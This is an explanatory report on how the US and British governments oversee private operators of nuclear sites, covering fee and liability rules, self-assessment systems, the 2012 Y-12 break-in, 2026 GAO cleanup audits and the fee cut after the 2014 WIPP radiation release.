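# How governments oversee private operators of sensitive facilities after safety failures

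## Why governments let private firms run dangerous facilities, and what control they keep

A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility is owned by the state and run under contract by a private firm, a university or a consortium. The contractor supplies the management and usually the staff, while the state supplies the land, the buildings and the money. The United States runs its nuclear weapons laboratories and factories this way, and Britain has used versions of the arrangement for weapons work and nuclear cleanup. After a serious failure at such a site, a government can do anything from sending more inspectors to taking over the work itself. How well those measures work is a practical question for nuclear agencies and, since 2026, for officials dealing with the companies that build and own the most capable artificial intelligence models.

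### A wartime arrangement

The model goes back to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The federal government asked the University of California to run the laboratory that became Los Alamos, in New Mexico. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university provided the managers and employees. Many people believed then, as they do now, that inflexible federal rules made it hard to recruit and keep scientists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021). An operator's employees are not civil servants, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to them. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) cites access to the management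 skills of industry and universities as another motive.

Today the Department of Energy uses a management and operating contract, a long-term agreement that covers a whole laboratory or plant. *Subpart 17.6* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the American government's purchasing code, sets the rules for these contracts. They suit work that needs government-owned or government-controlled facilities, for instance because private enterprise is "unable or unwilling" to use its own. The work should also be long-term, close to the agency's mission and largely separate from the contractor's other business.

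Under the same rules, the government keeps the powers of a state. An operator may guard the plant but may not otherwise exercise police or regulatory powers or decide basic government policy. The government must maintain a "special, close relationship" with the operator on safety, security, cost control and site conditions. Its officials should also ensure that the contract gives them broad and continuing rights to intervene in technical and managerial decisions.

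The main American example is the eight sites under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California are research laboratories. Workers at Pantex in Texas assemble and dismantle warheads. Y-12 in Tennessee handles uranium, the Kansas City campus in Missouri makes non-nuclear parts, and Savannah River in South Carolina supplies tritium, a radioactive gas that warheads need. The eighth site, in Nevada, hosts experiments.

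The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, put the operators' combined workforce at about 70,000 in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025). The NNSA's budget request, *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, puts it at about 60,000. The agency's federal staff fell from 1,991 in late 2024 to 1,755 in early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GAO: NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12%* (2026), leaving one federal employee, in any role, for every 34 to 40 contractor employees. The department's cleanup office also relies heavily on contractors. It spends about 95 percent of its $8 billion a year on contracting and has a contractor workforce of more than 25,000 (GAO, 2026).

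Running a site under a GOCO contract differs from selling the government a product. *Navy Taps BWXT for $189M Naval Reactor Fuel Contract* (McMiler, 2026) describes an ordinary purchase, in which the Navy is paying BWXT, a private manufacturer, to make reactor fuel for submarines and aircraft carriers at the company's plant in Erwin, Tennessee. The plant and its workforce remain BWXT's responsibility.

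The government is less involved when it licenses a facility than when it hires a contractor to run one. A commercial power company owns its reactor, hires its own staff and sells electricity for its own profit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, licenses the reactor and can restrict or stop its operation. But it does not pay the company, so it cannot cut a fee or put a contract out to tender. At a National Nuclear Security Administration site, by contrast, the Department of Energy owns the facility, pays the contractor and enforces the nuclear safety rules.

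In Britain, the state also owned the nuclear sites, but the company that ran a site held a licence from an independent nuclear regulator. In the cleanup programme, a private consortium, known as the parent body organisation, owned that company only for the length of its contract. When the consortium left, the company kept its licence and staff.

### Costs, fee and liability

An American operator puts little of its own money at risk. The government reimburses the allowable costs of running the site, including wages, and pays a fee on top. According to the National Research Council, the University of California received less than $10 million a year for each laboratory when it alone ran Los Alamos and Livermore. The NNSA later raised the fees to about $60 million for Los Alamos and $40 million for Livermore to attract industrial bidders. Each fee was still only about 3.5 percent of what the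 laboratory received from the department in fiscal 2010, which was $1.68 billion at Los Alamos and $1.15 billion at Livermore. At Livermore, 30 percent of the fee was fixed and 70 percent depended on performance. A variable fee based on the government's judgement of the year's work is called an award fee.

Fees of this size may not influence operators much. Some laboratory scientists feared that the larger fees would distort their managers' decisions, but when the council's committee asked them for specific cases, it received none. Senior NNSA officials also told the committee that award fees did not significantly motivate the laboratories. This was reassuring about the quality of science, which was the committee's concern, but if the officials are right, withholding the fee is also unlikely to discipline operators.

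Reimbursement also gives the government a less visible form of control, since it can refuse to pay for what it has not approved. The NNSA's *Section J, Appendix S, Human Resources*, part of its 2026 tender for Savannah River, requires the operator to get approval for the pay of its top official and other key personnel. The operator may not charge the government for bonuses to key personnel, and its spending on other staff's variable pay may not exceed 2 percent of total base salaries. Freedom from civil-service pay was one reason for creating the model, but these terms limit that freedom fairly tightly.

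Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Department of Energy also indemnifies its contractors for nuclear accidents, covering what they would owe to people who are injured or whose property is damaged. The limit is $16.6 billion for each incident in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), and the department can grant this cover until the end of 2065.

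According to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), the protection has been compulsory since 1988 in all of the department's contracts that carry a nuclear risk. It covers anyone who might be liable, with or without a contract. This would include an airline whose aircraft crashed into a reactor because someone neglected its engine, a case senators discussed in 1957. The protection applies even if the operator caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It covers sabotage and terrorism, but not acts of war or compensation claims by workers engaged in the activity.

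Owners of commercial reactors have a financial reason to watch each other for carelessness, which operators of weapons laboratories don't have. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, owners would owe up to about $158 million for each of the 95 covered reactors towards the rest, before a possible surcharge. The arrangement has never faced a large claim, though. The largest set of payments followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and came to about $71 million in current dollars.

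The Department of Energy defends its indemnity by arguing that it costs the government little, compensates victims quickly and has no adequate substitute. Critics of the act, focused mainly on the commercial power industry, call its liability limits an unjustified subsidy. At government sites, the more serious worry is that an operator that will not have to pay damages has less incentive to prevent accidents.

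Contractors and their staff still face some personal and financial risk. The 1988 amendments that made the indemnity compulsory also introduced civil penalties for contractors that break the department's nuclear safety rules. Employees and directors who break the rules "knowingly and willfully" can face criminal penalties. Until 2005, the law exempted seven named organisations from the civil penalties and automatically cancelled fines against nonprofit educational institutions. Congress then ended both protections, but capped a nonprofit operator's penalties at its total fee for the contract year in which the violation occurred.

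### The staff who stay when the operator leaves

A new operator cannot bring thousands of specialists with security clearances with it, so American contracts provide for most of the workforce to stay. Under the NNSA's terms for Savannah River, the staff work for the contractor, not the government. Within 90 days of the start of the handover, the incoming operator must give qualified incumbent employees first refusal of every job it intends to fill. Key personnel and the managers who reported directly to them do not have this right. Employees who stay keep their length of service and leave balances, and those who stay in the same position keep the same base pay. The new operator also takes on the existing pension plans.

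A change of operator replaces the parent companies and top management but very little else. The same technicians go on handling plutonium or tritium in the same buildings, at first under much the same procedures. A new operator may be the right remedy for a failure that began with the leadership, but it inherits any problem that began with old equipment, habits on the shop floor or the government's own supervision.

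When Los Alamos and Livermore passed from the university to new companies, their staff abruptly became corporate employees with less generous benefits. The National Research Council found that they widely believed the new contracts were not to their advantage, but few of them left. A senior Livermore manager estimated that annual turnover peaked at about 5 percent after the transition and the accompanying layoffs, and had since dropped.

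### Safety failures and the government's responses

A safety failure here means an accident, a security breach, or a loss of control over dangerous materials or systems. This is broader than a "nuclear incident" under the Price-Anderson Act, which must cause injury, illness, death, or the loss of property or its use. For example, it includes a break-in where intruders reach a store of weapons material but touch nothing, which would not count as a nuclear incident.

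Cost overruns are a separate problem from safety failures, although they take up much of the auditors' time. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that the NNSA's major construction projects were a combined $4.8 billion over budget in June 2025, up from $2.1 billion in its 2023 assessment. Over the same period, the accumulated delay rose from 9 years to 30. Two buildings of one uranium facility at Y-12 accounted for about 80 percent of the extra cost, and inadequate project management by the operators was among the common causes across the projects. Taxpayers pay for an overrun but still get the building, whereas a safety failure can harm neighbours and workers who had no say in the contract. However, the same operator is responsible for both cost and safety, and a manager under pressure to recover lost time may be tempted to hurry dangerous work.

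The measures open to a government after a safety failure run roughly from mildest to strongest:

1. In a closer inspection, the government sends more of its own staff or outside reviewers to check the operator's work and records.
2. A stop-work order halts some or all activity until the operator has shown that it can resume safely.
3. A lower rating in the yearly evaluation puts the government's dissatisfaction on record and can count against the operator later.
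4. The government can withhold some or all of the year's award fee, which reduces the profit of the operator's parent companies while the site's running costs are still covered.
5. A civil penalty fines the operator for breaking safety rules, and a criminal prosecution can reach individual employees and directors.
6. Non-renewal means that the government lets the contract run out and usually holds a re-tender, a new competition for the right to run the site.
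7. Early termination ends the contract before its agreed date, normally after a settlement of what each side owes.
8. Under public operation the state takes over the management itself, sometimes by taking ownership of the operating company.

The order is approximate. A long stop-work order can do more damage to a site's programme than a modest fine does to its operator, and a government may use several measures at once. The later steps are also harder for the government, because it needs the work to continue. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the work is so unusual that officials often have little room to hold a competition or change operators. Officials must review each management and operating contract at least once every five years. Before they replace an incumbent, they should consider its record, how a change would affect safety and national defence, and whether qualified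 competitors are likely to bid. An operator with no qualified rival has less reason to worry about that review, even if its safety record is poor.

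## Watching the operator: the Y-12 break-in of 2012 and the nuclear cleanup sites since

A government has to find out that something is wrong before it can cut an operator's fee or replace the operator. The Department of Energy gets much of its information about its sites from the companies that run them. This arrangement failed badly at the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee in 2012, and government auditors found some of the same weaknesses at three nuclear cleanup sites in 2026.

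### The break-in

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, which stores uranium that can be used in nuclear weapons. They defaced the building and hit its outer wall with a hammer, but did not get inside. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had long been known as one of the safest sites in the country. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General published its findings a month later in *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012).

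Several alarms went off and the guards noticed at once, but nobody promptly went to look. An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera. The rules forbade this, partly because an intruder can see where such a camera is pointing and stay out of its view. The camera showed the activists cutting their way in, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards mistook the activists hammering on the wall for maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning.

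The first guard to drive up stayed in his vehicle to take a phone call from a supervisor. He told investigators that he noticed the activists only when they walked over and "surrendered". He did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

A fixed camera covering where the activists came in had been broken for about six months. Part of another device had also failed. If it had worked, the guards would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the security zone. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because the staff who tested the equipment checked only that it was sending a signal.

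Y-12 ranked its cameras below "critical" equipment, so repairs could wait. Pantex, the warhead assembly plant, ranked its cameras as critical, and the department required repairs of critical equipment to start within 24 hours. A senior contractor official at Y-12 told investigators that critical repairs there should take 5 to 10 days, but later conceded this was only a goal.

The operator, B&W Y-12, was responsible for the security cameras, alarms and fences, while WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate government contract. WSI had raised many concerns about a new $85 million security system, but the operator's project manager treated many of them as improvements to make later.

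The government itself made some of the decisions that weakened security. The NNSA dropped a planned barrier while the building was under construction, and officials disagreed about whether money was the reason. In December 2011 the agency told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, and the guard company responded by ending its nightly interior patrols and reducing the number of roving patrols.

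### What the government's own staff knew

Federal officials at the site and the operator both received a daily report of all faulty security equipment. Neither worked out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed. The field office's quarterly reports to headquarters drew on the operator's self-assessments and described the security systems as working well. Senior NNSA officials considered Y-12 one of their better sites.

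When investigators asked why nobody had dealt with the backlog of repairs, federal officials blamed the contractor assurance system, the operator's own arrangements for finding, reporting and correcting problems. They said they could no longer intervene after it was introduced. If the operator had identified a fault and found a substitute, such as sending a guard to look whenever a broken device raised an alarm, the officials said they could not make it carry out the repair. One official had been told not to report on "how" the operator did its work, only on whether the work got done.

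This policy was only a few years old. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014), the NNSA's budget for physical security had doubled from about $360 million in fiscal 2001 to $728 million in 2008. Officials, operators and outside bodies complained of overly burdensome rules and too many inspections. Between 2010 and 2012, the department's independent inspectors, in its Office of Health, Safety and Security, replaced their full inspections of NNSA sites with narrower reviews. Some field offices also carried out fewer inspections and largely abandoned the annual security surveys that department policy required. They relied more on operators' self-inspections, which federal staff sometimes watched. People in the department called this approach "eyes on, hands off".

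The NNSA had certified Y-12's assurance system, but GAO found that the system did not track false alarms or the maintenance of security equipment. Investigators later concluded that problems with both had contributed to the break-in.

The department's independent inspectors gave no warning either. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, they reported that Y-12's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. They had examined only the alarms, which did go off in July, and not how guards would respond.

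### Consequences for the companies and officials

Y-12 stopped operations for two weeks. The NNSA put the guard company's contract under B&W Y-12 and demanded that B&W Y-12 explain why it should not lose its own contract. In late September the agency asked the operator to dismiss the guard company, and it did, according to ExchangeMonitor's *After Firing WSI, B&W Y-12 to Begin Absorbing Pro Force Work Today* (2014). The operator offered every active guard a job at the same wages and benefits. By the end of October it had hired 560 of the guard company's employees, according to Huotari's *B&W Y-12 takes over guard force, hires 560 WSI workers* (2012). Most of the people protecting the uranium were therefore the same as before, but one company now managed both the guards and their equipment.

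The operator, B&W Y-12, lost $12.2 million of its fee because of the break-in, according to Huotari's *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million* (2013). Of this, $10 million was a general deduction for poor management. The remaining $2.2 million or so was apparently all it could have earned for security that year, less than 4 percent of its total possible fee. It still received $35.9 million out of a possible $60.9 million, and it lost slightly more for other reasons than for the break-in. NNSA's yearly *Performance Evaluation Report for Babcock and Wilcox Y-12 Technical Services, LLC* called the break-in a "major failure" but rated the plant's operations satisfactory overall.

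Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman told Congress that the top three headquarters security officials responsible for Y-12 and the two most senior federal officials at the site had been removed from their positions, according to Nextgov's *Energy Officials Are Divided Over Nuclear Agency's Future* (2013). But congressional records show that a speaker at a House hearing complained that only a few guards had been fired and that some federal officials had simply moved to other posts. Oak Ridge Today's *NNSA reassigns two officials after Y-12 security breach* (2012) describes two such moves, including that of the field office's deputy manager, whose appointment the agency had announced only that July.

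B&W Y-12 also brought in a new site manager and a new head of security, according to the *Statement of Hon. Daniel B. Poneman* (2013). By March 2013 the NNSA had chosen a new operator for the plant, but a bid protest was delaying the change.

In late August 2012, as part of a follow-up inspection, the department's independent inspectors planned to test a sample of the guards on their knowledge of security. They sent the test and its answers to the field office and the operator for an accuracy check. The operator passed it to the guard company, where supervisors gave it to the guards. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in a patrol car. The company's staff insisted that they had taken it for a training aid and had not meant to cheat. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found this hard to believe.

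The inspectors had shown the test to the companies partly because federal security officials at the sites often did not know enough to review it themselves. The official responsible at Y-12 told investigators that commenting on the test was not his job. The NNSA denied that its approach to oversight was a cause and blamed a contractor official who had abused a position of trust. The inspector general replied that the companies would not have needed to see the test if federal staff had known more.

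### Three layers of monitoring

After the break-in, an NNSA task force found that the agency's way of assessing security was "biased against criticism". Poneman described the NNSA's three-stage replacement, in which the operator would assess itself, security officials at headquarters would assess the operator, and the department's independent inspectors would check both. Safety monitoring works similarly across the department, except that the federal staff closest to the operator are in the field office.

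The first layer is the operator's contractor assurance system. Under a department order, which GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) summarises, each system must have six elements:

1. A method for checking that the assurance system itself works.
2. Rigorous and credible self-assessments, which concentrate on the greatest risks and cover work that could have serious consequences.
3. A documented process for recording problems and ranking them by risk and priority.
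4. Timely reports to the contracting officer, the federal official who administers the contract.
5. Continuous improvement, including in how the operator plans work, identifies hazards and learns from mistakes.
6. Measures and targets that allow comparison with other operators, industry and research institutions.

Operators can decide how to meet these requirements, but the government must approve a description of each system, usually within about the first six months of the contract. The operator's managers can correct a fault faster than anyone else, and they are also the first to judge how serious it is.

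The field office has the most power over the operator. Its staff know the site and its hazards best, and they administer the contract. They can lower the operator's rating, recommend a smaller fee or demand a plan to correct a problem. The department expects them to reduce their checks where the operator's assurance system works well and increase them where it does not. They must still carry out a minimum number of their own checks at nuclear facilities, however good the system is.

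Outside reviewers are more independent but have less power to compel changes. The Office of Enterprise Assessments, which is part of the department but separate from the officials who manage the sites, now does the kind of independent inspection that the Office of Health, Safety and Security did in 2012. It has no management authority, so it cannot direct a field office or run an operator's work. Its influence depends partly on how it presents a problem. When GAO examined the earlier inspections, the NNSA or the operator had to draw up and carry out a corrective plan for a formal finding, but not for a suggested improvement. Between 2010 and 2012 the inspectors issued far fewer findings and more suggestions.

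The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a separate federal agency with five seats. It reviews how well the department protects public health and safety at defence nuclear sites, and it keeps resident inspectors at some of them. Its main formal power is to make recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond publicly but can reject them. It cannot fine an operator, stop work or change a contract.

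In August 2026 the board could not do even that because it had only one member and therefore no quorum, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). The campaigning post blames recent administrations of both parties for leaving the seats empty.

The board has also had trouble getting information. In the summer of 2026 its chair wrote to Congress that the board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or access to operational databases. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), an article about the Nevada weapons site, reported the complaint in November.

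The department may not act on the board's criticism even when it accepts it. In 2022 the board's staff reported that the department had no consistent criteria for judging whether an assurance system worked. The department agreed that it should develop some, but in January 2026 headquarters officials in its cleanup office told GAO that they knew of no concrete steps to do so.

### The audit of three cleanup sites

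GAO returned to this problem in August 2026 in a review of the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up waste from decades of weapons production and nuclear research. The auditors chose one contract at each of three sites: Hanford in Washington state, Idaho National Laboratory and Los Alamos. The Los Alamos contractor, N3B, handles old waste and does not run the weapons laboratory.

| Site | Value of the cleanup contract | Field office's verdict on the assurance system, 2021–2022 | Field office posts vacant, late 2025 |
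|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | $10 billion | Effective | 46% |
| Idaho | $6.4 billion | Effective | 38% |
| Los Alamos | $2.1 billion | No verdict | 62% |

The auditors could not determine how the Hanford and Idaho field offices had reached their conclusions. Neither office had defined "effective" or set criteria for it, and the department had not told them how to, so almost any record could count as a success.

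At Idaho, the operator recorded 15 radiological events between June 2024 and February 2025 that put workers at risk of too much radiation. Most happened during routine work. In some, workers failed to wear radiation monitors or ignored marked boundaries. One Idaho official pointed out to GAO that the operator's system had revealed the trend. But 15 events had occurred before anyone noticed the pattern, so the system could be judged either effective or ineffective. Headquarters officials did not know about the events until the auditors asked, although the field office said it had sent headquarters a report that included them.

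At Hanford, the operator reviewed a sample of 33 problems from its two most serious categories and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them. In another review, it found that its root-cause investigations lacked detail, which led to inadequate corrective actions. The operator found these faults itself, which suggests that part of its assurance system worked. But if a company wrongly marks a serious problem as solved, the federal staff who rely on its records may stop looking for it.

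The most direct evidence that the system discouraged people from reporting bad news came from Los Alamos. An independent review in 2023, which N3B's senior managers had requested, found that staff were reluctant to report problems and that managers pressed them to rate problems as minor. The same year, N3B discovered that its training programme had broken down at three nuclear facilities. Some staff were not properly qualified for their tasks, which included handling nuclear materials. A stop-work order followed and delayed waste disposal and cleanup by 90 days.

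The dates weaken some of the contrast between the verdicts and the failures. The field offices' verdicts covered 2021 and 2022. The radiological events at Idaho came later, so they do not show that the verdict there was wrong when officials gave it. The Hanford sample ran from January 2022 to October 2023, which overlaps with the period that site's verdict covered. The Idaho field office's declaration also described a serious violation of the rules for controlling hazardous energy.

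The three sites are not a representative sample, and the auditors did not claim that other operators performed as badly. A 2024 study by the Office of Enterprise Assessments, which GAO cites, provides better evidence about operators more broadly. It examined a representative sample of about 4,000 problems at nine of the department's sites and found that operators had handled 25 percent inadequately. Four operators had wrongly classed hundreds of breaches and shortcomings as optional improvements or lessons learned, then acted late or not at all. In many cases this made workers less safe.

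Officials did not use the contract to hold the operator to account for its assurance system at any of the three sites. Officials at Idaho and Los Alamos withheld some fee between fiscal 2022 and 2024, but the auditors found no evidence that the assurance system was a reason. At Los Alamos, the part of the discretionary fee that covered management, including the assurance system, was worth about $278,000 in fiscal 2022, while N3B received an average of about $219 million a year from the government. In the documents that set N3B's fee for 2023, officials praised its progress with the assurance system, although the independent review found that year that managers had not properly embraced it.

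Officials gave several reasons for not attaching a penalty or reward to the system. Some at headquarters thought that requiring operators to follow the department's order was enough, and that judging a system was subjective. They also worried that an operator that earned more for a good record would have a reason to leave out unfavourable figures. One field office had already seen an operator rate a problem as less serious than officials thought it was. If fees depended on the number of problems found, an operator might report trivial ones and neglect the rest.

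GAO recommended that the cleanup office define an effective system, decide how it will use the information, resume its checks on field offices, and write clear expectations and consequences into contracts. The department agreed to all four, and GAO still lists them as open.

### How far to trust an operator's own reports

One practical reason for self-monitoring is that federal staff could not find thousands of problems a year by themselves, and the operator's employees are there when something goes wrong. The Hanford operator in the audit identified 2,734 problems in fiscal 2024, while the field office tracked 346 for that company. Headquarters tracked only 64 across all its cleanup sites in 2024 and 2025 combined. A company that fears punishment for every problem it records may also record fewer of them.

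Lighter federal oversight also had some benefits in the years before the break-in. Officials and operators told GAO that coordinating their inspections reduced duplication and let them concentrate on the riskiest work. At two sites, they said they had more opportunity to look for the causes of problems instead of checking compliance with each rule. NNSA and plant officials at Kansas City also reported benefits from similar reforms, according to a separate 2014 GAO report. But the Kansas City plant makes non-nuclear parts, so a failure there would usually be less dangerous than one at a uranium store. Most of these claims were the opinions of people who had carried out the reforms, and NNSA had few figures to support them.

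The department's inspectors reviewed its other sites holding the most dangerous nuclear materials and concluded that the risks behind the break-in were concentrated at Y-12, so the break-in does not prove that self-monitoring fails everywhere. Some NNSA field offices had continued their own inspections and checked what the operators told them. The "eyes on, hands off" approach allowed a field office to do much more than Y-12's did.

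The case against self-monitoring is that federal officials can easily end up repeating the operator's opinion of itself. In *Nuclear Security*, his testimony to Congress as inspector general, Friedman (2013) reported that the NNSA and its operators still had no fully working assurance systems more than five years after the department began requiring them in 2007. The operators' self-assessments had not been good at finding weaknesses, and the measures they tracked were not clearly linked to those that determined their fees. He concluded that the NNSA's reliance on its operators might be unjustified unless federal staff checked the operators' claims more thoroughly.

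Contractors and federal staff still seem to disagree about how well the systems work. In a March 2026 survey by an association of the department's contractors, 62 percent of contractor employees called their systems "effective", while 67 percent of federal employees called them only "somewhat effective". Only 37 contractor employees and 24 federal employees replied, so the figures are weak evidence of opinion across the department.

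The criticism of self-monitoring is strongest where nobody outside the company checks its reports or acts on them. Y-12's field office already had the daily list of broken equipment, so a more detailed report from the company might have changed little. The office needed staff who understood what the faults meant together and believed they had the authority to order repairs.

After the break-in, the NNSA began regular security inspections from headquarters but soon stopped them. It also reorganised its headquarters security office twice. When GAO reported in 2014, field offices were still largely using the "eyes on, hands off" approach, with some adjustments.

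### Fewer people to do the checking

Both federal offices have since lost staff. The NNSA's federal workforce fell by nearly 12 percent between late 2024 and early 2026. The cleanup office shrank faster, from 1,272 employees to 856 between fiscal 2023 and 2025, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). This left vacant 45 percent of the posts it had said it needed, compared with the 17 percent GAO reported in 2024. The office now has one federal employee for roughly every 29 people working for its contractors.

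In fiscal 2025, 409 people left the cleanup office, most of them through the government's deferred resignation programme. Almost half of the 409 had held jobs that the office considers critical to its mission. Only 19 nuclear engineers remained, and 23 nuclear engineering posts were empty. By 2030, 35 percent of the remaining staff will be eligible to retire.

Drawing on the department's own assessments, GAO had already concluded in 2024 that too few staff and poor workforce planning had contributed to delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents in the cleanup programme. It warned that severe shortages threatened the office's ability to do its job. The 2026 update included staff and vacancy counts but not whether accidents had increased since 2024, so it does not show that the latest losses have made the sites more dangerous.

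The shortage has already changed how the office supervises its operators. Headquarters is supposed to check regularly whether each field office is overseeing its operator properly, but it has not kept to its schedule for these checks since 2020. Officials told GAO they had prioritized helping short-staffed field offices, for instance by sending people to join their inspections.

They also expect to rely more on contractor assurance systems, partly because they have too few staff. Under the department's order, the government's reliance on an operator's system should depend on the system's quality, but the office still has no agreed way of judging that quality.

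The office planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal 2026, fewer than half as many as had left the year before. In March 2026 it was also reassessing how many staff it needs, and a lower number would eliminate some of the vacancies without any hiring.

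## Ratings and fee cuts: Los Alamos after the 2014 radiation release

In an annual performance evaluation report, the NNSA rates each operator and recommends how much of its award fee to pay. In most years an operator loses only part of the fee. After a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in 2014, the agency withheld about 90 percent of what the laboratory's operator could have received. It based the cut on both the rating and a separate safety clause in the contract.

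### A drum of nitrate salts

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico is the only American repository for transuranic waste, which contains plutonium or other elements heavier than uranium and comes mostly from weapons work. On 14 February 2014 a 55-gallon drum burst there, 2,150 feet underground, when nobody was in the mine. The ventilation system switched to filters when a monitor detected radiation, but some contaminated air leaked past them and out through an exhaust duct.

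Tests found low levels of internal contamination in 21 people and no external contamination, according to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015). The department estimated their doses at less than 10 millirem, which is less than a person receives from natural background radiation in two weeks. It also found traces of plutonium and americium off site.

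The drum contained nitrate salts left over from recovering plutonium. Nitrates are oxidisers, so they help other materials burn. Before shipping the salts, workers had to mix them with something that would soak up liquid and make them less reactive. The laboratory's specialists had recommended a mineral absorbent, such as zeolite or clay cat litter. But the written procedure specified an "organic" absorbent, and workers used cat litter made from wheat.

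This put a fuel in the same drum as an oxidiser. Workers packed the drum in December 2013, and over the next ten weeks reactions in the mixture slowly heated it. The heat sped up the reactions, which produced more heat and gas, and this thermal runaway continued until the pressure forced the drum open.

Several checks should have prevented the accident. Reviewers at the laboratory approved the procedure without recognising how specifying an "organic" material would change the chemistry. The laboratory also failed to update its "acceptable knowledge" of the waste, the record of origin and contents that a repository relies on instead of analysing every drum. The repository therefore accepted drums that no longer matched their description.

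The department's Accident Investigation Board found that the direct cause of the accident was a reaction between incompatible materials. It also identified root causes, the underlying failures that would lead to similar accidents if nobody corrected them. The main one, it found, was that the operator, Los Alamos National Security, had not understood or properly followed its state hazardous-waste permit and the repository's requirements. The board also criticised the department's own field offices, which a cut to the operator's fee could not punish, for not making sure that the laboratory's repacking procedures had adequate controls and reviews.

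The repository did not bury waste again until January 2017, almost three years after the release. Until then, weapons sites across the country had nowhere to send their transuranic waste. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* (2014), a press release by a group critical of the laboratory, put the cost of reopening at half a billion dollars and predicted that it would double. The lower figure was almost eight times the maximum fee the operator could have received that year.

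### How a rating becomes a payment

The process starts with an evaluation plan, which sets out what the government wants from the operator. For fiscal 2014, which ran from October 2013 to September 2014, the plan that the NNSA (2013) agreed with Los Alamos had five goals, each worth 20 percent of the award fee:

1. The nuclear weapons programme.
2. Other national security work, such as preventing the spread of nuclear materials.
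3. Science, engineering and other missions, including environmental cleanup.
4. Operations and infrastructure.
5. Leadership, including the involvement of the operator's parent companies.

Safety came mainly under operations and infrastructure, along with security, construction, maintenance, business systems and legal work, and had no percentage of its own. The plan also described safety and security as "essential and implicit" in all the laboratory's work, and said that a serious accident could limit the ratings for other goals.

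Each goal had two kinds of criteria. "Contributing factors" were mostly subjective, such as running effective safety management or promoting a culture of self-criticism. "Site-specific outcomes" were the year's most important results and were often easier to verify. One was to finish a security upgrade and get the government's approval to use it to protect the most sensitive nuclear material. But some outcomes, such as a "measurable" improvement in safety culture, also required judgement. Officials considered all the criteria for a goal together when they chose its rating, rather than giving each one a fixed number of points.

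Government staff gave the operator feedback after each of the first three quarters. At the end of the year, the laboratory submitted a self-assessment and officials wrote the performance evaluation report. The laboratory's director could then make a case in person to the fee determining official, who alone decided the award fee. Creedon (2014), the NNSA's principal deputy administrator, announced that year's decision for Livermore in *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, DE-AC52-07NA27344, Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Fee*.

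The ratings came from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which limits how much of the award fee an agency can pay for each one:

| Rating | Share of award fee | What the operator must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100% | Exceeded almost all of the significant criteria |
| Very Good | 76–90% | Exceeded many of the significant criteria |
| Good | 51–75% | Exceeded some of the significant criteria |
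| Satisfactory | No more than 50% | Met the overall requirements |
| Unsatisfactory | 0% | Failed to meet the overall requirements |

To earn any of the top four ratings, the operator also had to meet the overall requirements for cost, schedule and technical performance. In an earlier review, the Government Accountability Office found that the NNSA's system allowed no award fee for unsatisfactory performance. The scoring system at the Energy Department's Office of Science, which has its own laboratories, was less strict and allowed an operator that fell short to receive up to 84 percent of the fee.

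The fee-determining official still had a lot of discretion. Los Alamos National Security earned 68 percent of its award fee for fiscal 2012, below the 80 percent it needed for an extra year on its contract. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the official granted a waiver that gave the company the extra year and a larger fee. The group discovered this only after suing for the full evaluation report. Congress later required the NNSA to notify it of such waivers, and the group says this requirement effectively ended them.

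### What the operator earned in fiscal 2014

Los Alamos National Security, whose main partners were the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel, could earn up to $40.0 million in award fee for fiscal 2014. Jacobson (2015), in *PERs Highlight Very Different Years for Los Alamos, Livermore in FY 2014*, gives the amounts it earned for each goal before the safety clause took effect:

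| Goal | Rating | Share earned | Award fee earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very Good | 87% | $7.0 million |
| Other national security work | Very Good | 80% | $6.4 million |
| Science and other missions | Satisfactory | 30% | $2.4 million |
| Operations and infrastructure | Unsatisfactory | 0% | $0 |
| Leadership | Satisfactory | 30% | $2.4 million |
| **All five goals** | | **45%** | **$18.2 million** |

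The accident affected several of these ratings. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2014) praises the laboratory's research, including its work on supernovae and Martian soil. But science shared a goal with cleanup, and the failures in handling waste lowered the rating for that goal to Satisfactory. Those failures were also the main reason operations were rated Unsatisfactory, and operational problems outweighed what the agency considered good leadership in other areas.

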